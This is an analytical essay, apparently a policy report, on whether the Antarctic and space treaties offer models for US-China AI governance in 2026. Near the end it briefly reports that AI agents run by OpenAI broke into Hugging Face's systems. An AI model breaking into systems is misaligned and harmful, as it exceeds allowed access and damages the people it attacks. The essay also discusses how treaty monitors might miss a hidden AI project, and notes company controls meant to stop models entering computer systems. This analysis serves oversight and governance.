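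The Madrid Protocol bans mineral activity but allows scientific research, and does not define either. For years a Russian ship, the *Akademik Alexander Karpinsky*, has run surveys that could count as either. It tows airguns that send sound into the seabed, and the echoes show the layers of rock below. The results can help geologists study how continents broke apart and help oil companies decide where to drill. In 2025 a German-led team used the ship's data from 1994 to explain the origin of an undersea plateau.

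Rosgeo, the Russian state company that runs the surveys, told Daily Maverick in 2021 that they were lawful research. But Walters quotes a 2017 report by Rosgeo's polar subsidiary. That report describes the work as "of a geopolitical nature" and as securing Russia's part in any future development of Antarctic minerals. The subsidiary's 2022 report cites a government decree that lists forecasting the continent's mineral potential among the aims.

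British newspapers reported in 2024 that Russia had discovered 510 billion barrels of oil and gas in the Antarctic. The Wilson Center's *Antarctic Diplomacy in a BRICS+ World* traces the figure to a 2020 Rosgeo document about the region's prospects, so it was an estimate, not a new find.

Experts disagree about whether the surveys are legal. Alan Hemmings, a specialist in Antarctic governance, calls them "manifestly mineral prospecting". Jane Rumble, the head of polar affairs at the British Foreign Office, told a parliamentary inquiry in May 2024 that she saw no evidence of a breach. The inquiry's report, the Environmental Audit Committee's *The UK and the Antarctic environment* (2025), concluded that the nature and intent of the surveys cast doubt on Russian compliance.

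The abandoned minerals convention supports Hemmings, since it defined prospecting as looking for areas with potential for later development, which is close to what Rosgeo's subsidiary says it does. The Antarctic Treaty requires the parties to share scientific results, but the subsidiary stopped posting regular expedition reports after protests in Cape Town, where the ship calls. If Russia released the data, its claim to be doing science would be easier to believe.

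Even on Hemmings's reading, Russia has not started mining. It appears to be preparing for a time when the ban might end.

### Disputes over new voting members

India got its vote within a month of joining the treaty, but Canada and Belarus have waited several years. The parties reached no consensus on either country at their meetings in Milan in 2025 and Hiroshima in 2026. In Hiroshima, they also considered Türkiye.

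Countries are supposed to earn a vote at Antarctic Treaty meetings by doing substantial research in Antarctica, but Daily Maverick attributes the delay in admitting new voting members to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. China and Russia have blocked Canada, while Ukraine, which has a vote, has blocked Belarus, a Russian ally. The Odessa Journal reports that in 2026 Ukraine supported Canada and Türkiye but asked the meeting to postpone a decision on Belarus.

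Only 29 of the Antarctic Treaty's 58 parties have a vote. The members once told Malaysia that any country could earn a vote through research. That answer is less convincing if a country does the research and is still denied a vote because of a dispute outside Antarctica.

### Who may profit from the Moon

The Moon Agreement of 1979 was an attempt to set rules for the Moon's resources before anyone could mine them. It treated them as the common heritage of mankind, a principle that governments later applied to the deep seabed. Only a handful of states ratified the agreement, none of them a spacefaring power (Sandler 2025, *Governing Outer Space*). The Strategist attributes this to the common heritage principle and the sharing of benefits that usually goes with it.

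Early agreement had worked for territory in 1967, when each superpower feared that the other would reach the Moon first. Sharing resources offered the leading space powers no similar protection, and would have meant giving part of any future profit to countries that could not yet get there.

National laws have since filled the gap. In 2015 the United States gave its citizens the right to own and sell resources they extract in space, and Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017. In 2020 NASA contracted American, Japanese and Luxembourg companies to collect lunar soil and sell it to the agency.

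That year the United States also launched the Artemis Accords, a set of voluntary principles for exploring the Moon, which had 59 signatories by December 2025. Signatories interpret the non-appropriation rule as allowing states to extract resources. The Accords also provide for "safety zones" around operations, and others should coordinate before entering them. An American official told Reuters that Washington preferred to work with "like-minded nations" because a United Nations treaty would take too long. Russia and China have refused to join and plan their own lunar research station.

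Suppose an American company digs ice from a crater near the Moon's south pole. Under the Accords, the company owns the ice, nobody owns the crater, and other signatories should consult the United States before approaching the mine. China has not signed the Accords and could cite the Outer Space Treaty's guarantee of free access to every part of the Moon. If the company stayed for thirty years, China could also argue that the United States had acquired the crater "by means of use or occupation", which the treaty forbids. No international body is responsible for settling such a dispute.

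### Weapons against satellites

The 1967 treaty does not ban conventional weapons that attack satellites. This mattered little for a few years, but *The Province of All Mankind* recounts that the Soviet Union then resumed its anti-satellite tests in late 1975. The United States responded in 1977 by contracting for a new weapon to be launched from an aircraft.

President Carter also opened talks on limiting anti-satellite weapons in June 1978. They failed after three rounds, partly because the United States was behind in these weapons and partly because neither side could define what to ban. Almost any long-range missile, missile defence or manoeuvring satellite could be adapted to destroy a satellite. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 then ended the good relations the talks had depended on.

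President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, which he announced in 1983, included plans for thousands of interceptors in orbit to destroy missiles. In 1987 the Soviet Union launched a test model of a laser platform meant to attack such a system, but the model fell into the Pacific. Neither government had to leave the Outer Space Treaty to pursue these weapons, because they were conventional.

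China tested an anti-satellite missile in 2007. In 2008 China and Russia proposed a treaty against placing any weapon in space, but the draft did not cover missiles fired from the ground, which both countries have, and had no means of verification. The United States, which could quickly build satellites that attack other satellites, opposed a binding ban. Völkerrechtsblog's *Let Those Without Sin Cast the First Stone* (2024) concludes that each side was protecting its own strengths. In April 2022 the United States promised to stop testing anti-satellite missiles, but the promise does not bind other countries.

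### The dispute over a Russian nuclear weapon

In February 2024 Mike Turner, an American congressman on the House Intelligence Committee, warned of a serious threat to national security, and reports soon linked it to a Russian space weapon. Some reports described a nuclear-powered satellite that would jam communications, while others described a nuclear bomb that would explode in space and disable satellites. The Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit but not nuclear-powered satellites. The American government later accused Russia of developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, and Russia denied it.

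In April the United States and Japan proposed a Security Council resolution affirming the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Russia and China first tried to extend it to weapons of every kind. When that failed, Russia vetoed the resolution and China abstained. In May Russia proposed its own resolution covering all weapons, which failed with seven votes for, seven against and one abstention.

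Kuramitsu (2024), in *UN Reaffirms Outer Space Treaty*, reports that the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the matter on 2 December that year by 167 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions. Russia said it did not object to reaffirming existing obligations, but that doing nothing more might seem to legitimise other weapons. Before 1963, the Soviet Union had similarly refused a narrow ban on orbital weapons without a wider agreement.

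The resolution also calls on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit. The treaty forbids only placing them there, so Russia could lawfully build one and keep it on the ground. The General Assembly cannot change that, because its resolution is not binding.

Since then, scientists and arms control experts have focused on how to detect such a weapon, including at a meeting in Geneva in May 2026. *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026) raises the possibility that major powers have already put nuclear weapons in space, but calls the idea "speculative at best".

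### Whether the treaties still restrain states

The astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan argue that Cold War institutions no longer govern space effectively. They point out that the Outer Space Treaty has no way to enforce its rules or definitively settle disputes, and relies on goodwill that has faded. They also think governments are failing to supervise private companies properly. Yet they consider the treaty "our best option to date" and want future law to protect space as an environment.

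Sandler is more confident about the existing rules. He argues that the space treaties are the only rules that all spacefaring states consistently follow, and that their main defect is vagueness.

The two views are easier to compare when the original bans are separated from the subjects they left open.

| Rule | Record by 2026 | Gap that has widened |
|---|---|---|
| No new claims in Antarctica | Held, even after Argentina and Britain fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982 | Control of fishing and tourism |
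| No military bases in Antarctica | Held, with inspections still taking place | Civilian research that may also serve armed forces |
| No mining in Antarctica | Held, but not yet tested by profitable deposits | The line between research and prospecting |
| No national claims in space | Held | Ownership of resources and control of the ground around a mine |
| No nuclear weapons in orbit | No proven breach | Development on the ground, and conventional anti-satellite weapons |

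Most of Barentine and Venkatesan's evidence concerns the last column. It shows that the treaty has failed to keep up, not that states ignore it. Russia's conduct in 2024 fits this reading, since it denied the American accusation and claimed to support the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. But that ban is also the rule under most strain. When diplomats first discussed it, satellites were worth little to either side's armed forces. They are now valuable enough that a state with fewer of them might gain from destroying them all.

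Sandler proposes that the parties to the Outer Space Treaty meet regularly, so that they could agree on what its terms mean without formally amending it. The Antarctic Treaty's parties already meet regularly. They adopted the mining ban a little over three years after the minerals convention, as the Cold War was ending, but since 2022 they have been unable to agree on whether to give Canada a vote or the emperor penguin special protection. A regular conference on space would give governments somewhere to settle the meaning of "appropriation", but if it worked by consensus, Russia, China or the United States could each block an agreement.

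## The arguments for and against using these treaties as a model for AI

Verity Harding has argued since 2020 that the Outer Space Treaty holds lessons for artificial intelligence. She was global head of policy at the AI company Google DeepMind and now directs a project on AI and geopolitics at the University of Cambridge. She uses the treaty as evidence that rivals can agree on principles for a technology they do not yet understand, but she does not suggest copying its articles.

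### Harding's case for the 1967 treaty

Harding (2020), in *Lessons from history*, sees the same conditions in the Cold War and today: a scientific advance of great potential, uncertainty about when and how it will arrive, fear of what could go wrong, and hostile superpowers. Many people in AI therefore doubt that governments could agree even on general principles. She answers that governments did agree in 1967, "at a time at least as unsafe and complicated as today's world".

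She assumes that danger was an obstacle the superpowers overcame, but it may also have helped them agree. Coming close to nuclear war over Cuba probably made both governments readier to accept the test ban and the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. A tense period without such a scare might lead to less agreement.

Harding also credits political leadership, above all Kennedy's promise to put a man on the Moon, which she thinks pushed governments to make policy for a new technology. Her book *AI needs you* (2024) gives similar credit to Eisenhower and Johnson. This argument holds only if leaders' choices mattered more than their circumstances. In October 1962, Kennedy approved a ban on orbital weapons but Moscow turned it down, so American leadership was not enough by itself.

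She calls the treaty's limited scope "a feature and not a flaw". The negotiators did not wait until they could foresee everything, so a legal framework existed before anyone landed on the Moon. The business news site Quartz adds that the treaty's wording is firm, while statements of AI ethics are vague. It contrasts the flat ban on military bases on celestial bodies with the OECD's principle that "AI should benefit people and the planet". But the treaty's promise to benefit all countries is just as general, and American senators made sure it created no specific duty.

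Starting with a modest treaty is an advantage only if governments later build on it. They added more space treaties, but they still haven't agreed on who may profit from the Moon.

Harding admits that the treaty cannot deal with space debris or with plans for war between satellites. She also writes that its negotiators never expected private companies to have the means to explore space. This is not quite right, because they wrote Article VI with companies in mind. But they set no clear rules for buying and selling what companies might extract.

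In the BCG Henderson Institute interview *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*, Harding warns against calling AI an arms race, because "we're making it true by using the analogy". She also considers nuclear arms control the wrong comparison. Turbov (2026) similarly argues in *Beyond the AI arms race* that talk of a race between the United States and China leads Western policymakers to overlook international forums that already cooperate on using AI. Yet the Outer Space Treaty was a nuclear arms control agreement between two states in the middle of an arms race. That supports Harding's hope for an agreement on AI, but it weakens her claim that the language of an arms race hinders one.

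### A place and an industry

The law professor Simon Chesterman shares Harding's wish for more public involvement in AI but doubts her examples. Her book describes AI, like space in the 1950s, as "a new frontier and a blank sheet for global norms". In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), Chesterman considers this an exaggeration and adds that space was never a blank sheet either.

Rules for a frontier can start with a line on a map, as the Antarctic Treaty's do, but AI is an industry whose products run on computers all over the world. Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* points out that AI is more widespread than nuclear technology and more deeply embedded in commerce, and that its capabilities spread easily once they exist as software. The essay argues that the 2015 climate agreement is a better model because it is more flexible than a classic treaty.

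The objection holds if AI has no part that a rule could single out. The specialised chips that train the most advanced systems may be such a part, since they are physical goods that few companies can make. Other writers doubt that controlling such inputs would be enough. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* notes that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips within a year of the United States tightening its chip controls. It adds that nobody can inspect a model as they would a reactor.

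This is a stronger argument against borrowing from nuclear non-proliferation than against borrowing from the Outer Space Treaty. Non-proliferation works partly by keeping materials away from states that lack them. In 1967, neither superpower could stop the other from building rockets or look inside the other's satellites. They agreed because each was willing to hold back if the other did.

### Companies, users and the price of restraint

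Chesterman thinks the most important divide in AI may be between governments and companies, rather than between East and West or North and South. In 1967, the two leading governments ran the space programmes that they agreed to limit. By 2022, companies had released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford University tracked. Chesterman argues that the public wants restraint but has little power over companies, which could restrain themselves but don't want to limit their profits.

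International organisations are also poorly suited to dealing with companies directly. When the United Nations General Assembly adopted its first resolution on regulating AI in 2024, it could only encourage the private sector to obey the law. Chesterman calls Harding's choice of the space race as an example "curious", because private interests now drive space exploration and Elon Musk, who is also a leading figure in AI, dominates the American programme. Chesterman also thinks Harding relies too much on great leaders, and he sees little hope of such leadership from Donald Trump.

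His argument holds only if governments are unable or unwilling to control their companies. But he notes that China broke up some of its largest technology companies between 2020 and 2023 and accepted enormous losses in their share value. Elsewhere, the obstacle seems to be mainly a lack of political will, and a government that wanted an AI treaty badly enough could impose it on its own companies.

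Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation raised a different problem when Quartz asked him about Harding's essay. Businesses already use algorithms everywhere, whereas nobody had walked on the Moon in 1967. If early rules work only because nobody yet depends on what they restrict, it is too late for such rules to work for most ordinary uses of AI, though it may not be for capabilities that no company has released.

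Khan also wanted a body that could revise the rules, since any fixed text goes out of date. The Antarctic Treaty comes closer to this than the Outer Space Treaty, because its parties meet regularly and have added to it. But regular meetings help only while the members can agree. *Decisions at the end of the world* (2026), a study of the parties' decisions, finds that the system is increasingly unresponsive to environmental problems and that non-binding measures are replacing binding ones.

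Chesterman also compares AI with the atomic bomb. When Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology in 1953, the world had seen Hiroshima, but in 2025 Chesterman saw no comparable evidence of harm from AI. One serious incident could change that. The Antarctic Treaty also shows that governments do not always need a catastrophe to agree on rules, since fear of a future quarrel was enough in 1959.

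Much of the record suggests that the two superpowers mostly gave up things of doubtful value. If so, their restraint may be a poor guide to AI, which governments and companies want very much. Chesterman observes that most governments outside the European Union have avoided new AI laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage. This objection rules out a treaty limiting AI in general, but still allows for a ban on a particular use that each side fears in the other's hands and values little in its own.

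### Putting domestic rules first

Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, doubts that governments should begin with a treaty. Ball (2025) accepts in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that AI may one day need global governance but sees "currently no path to achieving it", because the United States and China are in conflict over too much else. He proposes that a government license several private bodies to set safety standards. Developers could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit them every year. In return, nobody could sue them for harm that customers caused by misusing their products, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

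Ball expects brief opportunities for international agreement to arise later, and thinks the United States could use them best if it already had rules that worked at home. Private bodies could then spread those rules to other countries more easily than governments could.

He also argues that every country has the right to decide how to use AI, and that policing even extreme uses might require worldwide surveillance. That is a problem for a treaty about use, but a treaty about development would require monitoring far fewer organisations, since Ball himself says a small number of firms build the most advanced systems.

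The superpowers reached agreements in 1959 and 1967 despite their conflict, so Ball needs to point to more than rivalry to explain why agreement is impossible now. The United States has already tried his own remedy in space, taking its national law on space resources abroad through the Artemis Accords, which Russia and China refused to join. Domestic rules can spread among friendly states this way, but a rival may see them as an attempt to make its competitor's law universal.

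The International Geophysical Year (IGY) supports Ball's argument better than either treaty does. Private scientific unions wrote its rules, and governments later put some of them into the Antarctic Treaty. But scientists shared the least information where military secrets were involved. Private bodies that audit AI companies would need access to information that the companies and their governments guard much more closely.

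### What makes a historical comparison informative

How similar two cases must be depends on what someone wants to prove. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that such comparisons can be useful even where the technologies differ greatly, because they supply concepts such as deterrence, identify approaches likely to fail, and make ambitious proposals easier to take seriously.

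Harding mostly uses the Outer Space Treaty for the last of these purposes. She needs only one example to refute the claim that hostile powers never agree on a new technology. Someone who proposes a similar treaty for AI also has to prove that whatever made the Outer Space Treaty work is present for AI.

Hatz repeats two warnings from the works she reviewed: history does not show what would have happened otherwise, and a single case may have turned out as it did by chance. Looking at failures helps with both problems. Harding's three main examples, the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the early internet, all produced lasting rules or institutions, so they cannot show what distinguishes success from failure. Chesterman's essay also covers a book by the historian Waqar Zaidi on failed attempts to put aviation and atomic energy under international control.

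The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a rule for space in 1963, but their anti-satellite talks of 1978 and 1979 failed because neither side could define what to ban. That failure raises the question of whether governments can define what an AI treaty would ban, which the success of 1967 alone would not have raised.

In *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, Harding says she is more interested in the treaty than in how American and Soviet satellites compared. This leaves out part of why the two countries agreed, because Moscow stopped objecting to spy satellites only once it had useful ones of its own.

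In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compare five security arrangements more systematically. They ask what each is for, what powers it has, who governs it, and what happened when a member broke the rules. They conclude that verification is essential. Their clearest evidence is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union secretly ran a weapons programme with more than 50,000 workers from 1973 to 1991, and the outside world learned of it only from defectors.

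Neither the Antarctic Treaty nor the Outer Space Treaty is among the five. Adding the Outer Space Treaty complicates the conclusion, because it gives no one the right to inspect satellites, yet no one has proved a breach of its ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. A country could hide germ weapons in laboratories, but a useful force of orbiting bombs would have needed many visible launches and would have added little to existing missiles. A ban on dangerous AI could therefore work without inspectors only if a large violation would be hard to hide and a small one would not matter much.

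### Borrowing single features

Several works in Hatz's review recommend combining parts of different agreements instead of copying one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a paper outside that review, regards the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents for AI rules that need enforceable commitments and inspections. The Antarctic and space treaties could supply other parts of an AI agreement.

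An AI treaty could borrow the Antarctic Treaty's rule for setting a dispute aside. Suppose that China considers American controls on chip exports unlawful, and the United States will not give them up. A treaty on testing AI systems could provide that countries neither accept nor reject the controls by joining. Each government could then sign without giving up its position, as Argentina and Britain did over the Antarctic Peninsula.

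The Antarctic Treaty's ban on strengthening territorial claims would be much harder to apply to AI. It works because ownership of territory is a legal status, so governments can set aside a dispute over it by agreeing not to change it. A more capable AI system gives its owner an advantage whatever governments agree, so a similar ban could not stop the competition to build one.

Another part of the model is banning something before it exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty under which no member would develop AI that surpasses human intelligence. It contrasts this with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which tries to contain weapons that already exist. Because nobody knows how much more progress it would take to produce such a system, the draft also forbids work that would materially advance towards one,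 and lets only members own chips that could lead to one if unsupervised.

The draft goes much further than the 1967 ban, which forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit but not building them on the ground. Leading states will also accept an early ban only if they expect to gain little from what they give up. Every space power ignored or rejected the Moon Agreement, although nobody was yet mining the Moon. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same idea to a case where agreement may be possible. It predicts that rapid progress in AI will make the settlement of space urgent, and suggests that a new space treaty could require broad international consent for missions beyond the solar system. Governments might accept this, it argues, because few of them care about the subject yet.

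Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty answers part of the objection about companies. A similar rule for AI would make each government responsible for what its developers do and require the government to authorise and supervise them. Companies would not have to sign anything, and the United Nations would not have to deal with them. This works if each developer clearly belongs to one country and that country's government can supervise it. It would work less well for a model that anyone can download, because the people who modify it may be in any country.

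The Antarctic Treaty also tied founding membership and votes to research on the continent. Wasil and colleagues found a similar practice at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology. They suggest that an AI agreement could give permanent seats or extra power to the leading AI nations. This assumes that the consent of the countries with the most advanced AI matters most, and that other countries will tolerate the arrangement.

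Existing AI initiatives do not follow that rule. Chesterman cites a United Nations study of prominent international initiatives, which found that the seven wealthy democracies of the G7 belonged to all of them and more than a hundred countries belonged to none. China is not in the G7. Membership based on contribution would bring China in, just as the IGY brought the Soviet Union into the Antarctic talks, but most of those hundred countries would still have no vote. Wasil and colleagues point out that the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies help members with peaceful uses of the technology, which gives less powerful countries a reason to join. But technical help would not have answered Malaysia's objection to the Antarctic Treaty, which was about who made the decisions.

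## Which of the conditions hold for AI in 2026

Six conditions helped Washington and Moscow agree on Antarctica and space:

- Restraint cost little, because most of what the treaties banned had doubtful military value.
- The rules came early. No state had a base on the Moon or a bomb in orbit.
- In space, the two governments could bind everyone who mattered, because they ran or paid for the rockets and the weapons.
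- Each side could expect to see any cheating that was large enough to matter.
- Scientists from both sides already worked together.
- A shared scare had made leaders readier to compromise.

None of the Antarctic and space agreements met all six conditions. The Antarctic Treaty came before the Cuban missile crisis, and scientists in the International Geophysical Year had shared less about rockets and satellites than about any other subject. A missing condition therefore makes an agreement on AI less likely but does not rule it out. The governments that matter most are those of the United States and China, which President Trump ranks first and second in AI.

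### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The Trump administration now calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, and its talks with China use the term.

- May: Trump and Xi Jinping agree in Beijing to start new talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.
- September: Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent meets Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. China's commerce ministry calls this the first dialogue on AI. Bessent proposes that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.
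- 25 September: After a summit in Washington, the White House announces a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". It is to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The two governments also agree to set up a channel for reporting incidents.
- 19 November: Trump and Xi meet again, in Shenzhen.
- 20 November: Bessent says the two leaders agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Trump announces "joint guardrails".

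According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent had said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. A week later the talks were still due, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement specified who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session since then, so the leaders' meeting may have taken the place of the talks.

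That meeting produced little that anyone can examine. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no written statement that includes the military understanding. A Czech report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. It adds that Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions on nuclear weapons under human control. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody has said what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them.

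In 1963 the General Assembly adopted an agreed text on orbital weapons within four weeks of the Soviet offer, whereas the military understanding of 2026 is still known only through Bessent's description. The two presidents may have another chance to agree on a written text in December, when Reuters expects them to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Restraint is cheap only for some uses

In 1962 the Pentagon could announce that it had no programme for orbital bombs, but no American official could say that about advanced AI. After Shenzhen, Trump said he would accept "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Bessent blames Chinese models for AI-based attacks and thinks American companies can best defend the country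 by staying ahead. If he is right, slowing down would leave the United States less protected as well as poorer.

The rule on military decisions seems to require governments to give up much less. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", and governments have their own reasons to keep a person in charge of starting a major operation. But how much they would give up depends on terms that nobody has defined. An article on Centrum.cz raises the question of whether one approval would be enough for a whole operation or a commander would have to confirm every strike. With a single approval, an army could automate nearly everything that follows the order, whereas confirming every strike would make it fight more slowly than an opponent that ignored the rule.

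Both militaries have a reason to prefer the looser reading. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide and act faster than its adversaries. The American defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September.

Some companies say they can slow down. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Roytburg thinks this undercuts the industry's usual argument that competition prevents any company from stopping. Altman's statement is weaker evidence about a treaty, because a company that slows down voluntarily can choose when to resume.

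China could also ask for something in return for its agreement. Roytburg lists looser American controls on advanced chips among Xi's main requests in September. Instead, the US Commerce Department tightened them on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The new rules cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Two Chinese ministries objected, but Xi still told Trump that the countries should work together against AI risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

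Beijing has complained about chips without publicly making the AI talks depend on them, unlike Moscow, which for years refused any limit on space weapons unless American bases closed. Beijing could still make that link. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the September exchange within trade consultations, where negotiators routinely swap concessions. Trump has left little room for a deal on chips, since he says he wants to sell China only older ones and could accept selling it none.

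### What governments could still ban early

For most uses of AI, it is too late to agree on rules before the capability exists. Armies already use AI to recognise objects in drone footage and to analyse intelligence. An early rule could only cover something that no company or army can yet do, or that nobody yet wants to do.

Some people in the industry think such a rule is still possible for the most serious risk. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer at Meta, published an essay that rejected a "handover" of society to AI. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are, and urged researchers to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence before 2027.

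Both assume there is still time, but neither shows how much. In the early 1960s each superpower could follow much of the other's progress in space by watching its launches. A company can improve an AI system for months before anyone outside sees the result, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. If it acts earlier, it has to describe something that does not exist yet, which may be even harder than defining an anti-satellite weapon was in the 1970s.

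Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed to the Security Council that countries start with smaller, easier agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's promises, and later a global alert system. Most governments have already renounced biological weapons by treaty, so they would give up almost nothing by agreeing to the ban. It also wouldn't change the competition between the United States and China.

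### Whether two governments can bind the developers

In early December the White House agreed on deadlines with six companies that had signed its voluntary accord on AI: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December each has to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027 each has to set minimum standards for internal control, and an independent committee of its board has to review whether the company is keeping to the accord. One purpose of the controls is to stop models from entering computer systems unexpectedly, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, a Romanian report based on Reuters.

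These deadlines show that the government can bring most of the leading American developers together and get promises from them, but not that it can make a company keep a promise that costs it money. The United States could impose binding rules by law, but Trump told the United Nations in September that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. So on the American side, this condition depends more on what the president wants than on his powers.

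China can discipline its large technology companies, but neither government can take back a model that a company has released for anyone to download. Bessent complains that foreign models of this kind, most of them Chinese, are multiplying. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, told the Security Council that they also help defenders.

If Trump is right that no other country comes close, an agreement between two governments could cover the most advanced systems. But other countries may resist a rule that the two write alone. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". India and Malaysia objected to the Antarctic Treaty's exclusive membership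 on similar grounds, but the treaty survived. Other countries' support would matter more for AI if companies could move their work to countries outside the agreement.

### What monitors could see

Researchers who want to verify an AI agreement usually start with the specialised chips that train the most capable systems, because the data centres that hold them use so much power that they are hard to hide. Hatz describes several proposals that treat these chips like the uranium and plutonium that nuclear inspectors count.

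START I, the Soviet-American treaty that reduced long-range nuclear weapons, shows how such counting can work. Foreign inspectors stayed at certain sites around the clock. According to Wasil and colleagues, the inspectors could check every vehicle and container large enough to hold an item the treaty limited. They did not need to understand everything that happened inside the sites, because a missile could not leave without passing them.

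Monitors at a data centre could similarly count the chips that arrive and measure how much power the building uses, then estimate roughly how much computing took place. But they could not tell from this whether the chips were used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model, and the finished model could leave the building over a cable. To learn more, monitors would need access to records or software that companies regard as trade secrets. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a way of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention partly for a similar reason, to protect companies' confidential information.

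Whether counting chips would be enough depends on how many a violator needs. Suppose, using invented figures, that monitors can account for 95 per cent of a country's advanced chips and that a forbidden project would need 10 per cent of them. The missing 5 per cent would be too few to run the project in secret. If engineers then found a way to do the same work with 2 per cent of the chips, the missing ones would be more than enough, even if monitoring were just as good as before. The number of chips a violator needs could fall every year, unlike the number of bombs needed for a useful force in orbit.

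The November chip rules may make some monitoring easier. To stop Chinese customers from renting restricted chips abroad, data centres have to know who their customers are, and monitors of an AI treaty would need the same information. Trump also said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres in other countries. If he keeps to that, more of these companies' chips will be in the United States, where the government can supervise them, but a Chinese inspector would need American permission to visit.

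So far neither government has offered the other any way to verify compliance. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that they have not explained how anyone would monitor even the military understanding.

### Scientists who talk but do not measure together

Scientists from the two countries have been in contact about AI risks for several years. At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, more than twenty governments, including those of the United States and China, agreed that many of these risks were best addressed through international cooperation. The summit led to the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Also in 2023, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western researchers, called for "coordinated global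 action on AI safety research and governance", as Wasil and colleagues note.

The United Nations has since created a scientific panel on AI. Bengio, one of its co-chairs, told the Security Council in September that the goal was AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". Roytburg noticed that Xi used nearly the same language at the White House the next day. The IGY also gave governments phrases that they later wrote into treaties. Xi may have taken the idea from the panel, but Chinese officials had their own reasons to use it.

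The AI bodies lack the IGY's common plan of measurements and its open data centres. The safety report and the UN panel mostly assess other people's research. Companies own the most revealing evidence about advanced models, such as the results of tests before release and records of failures. An assessment also leaves governments with nothing to settle afterwards, whereas the IGY left them with stations in Antarctica whose future they had to decide.

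Exchanging testing methods, as Bessent wants to do, would come closer to shared work. Hatz cites research on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that complex technology is hard to discuss without exposing sensitive information, so cooperating on it takes more trust. AI tests are likely to raise the same difficulty, because a test that reveals a model's weakness also shows a rival what the model can do. The former American officials in Chow's article count this as an advantage, since Washington could learn about Beijing's progress and vulnerabilities from the talks. Lloyd Berkner had a similar interest in intelligence, and the IGY still worked.

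### The opening after the summer

In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. Delangue told the Security Council that his staff tried to defend the company with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. At the same meeting, Altman and Amodei, whose companies compete, both asked governments for a system to share reports of such incidents.

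Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to new talks between the United States and China, so the incident did not cause the talks, though it may have influenced what they covered. Bessent proposed the notification system in September, after the attack, and it is the most concrete thing the two governments have agreed to set up. The Cuban missile crisis similarly added urgency to test ban talks that had begun years earlier.

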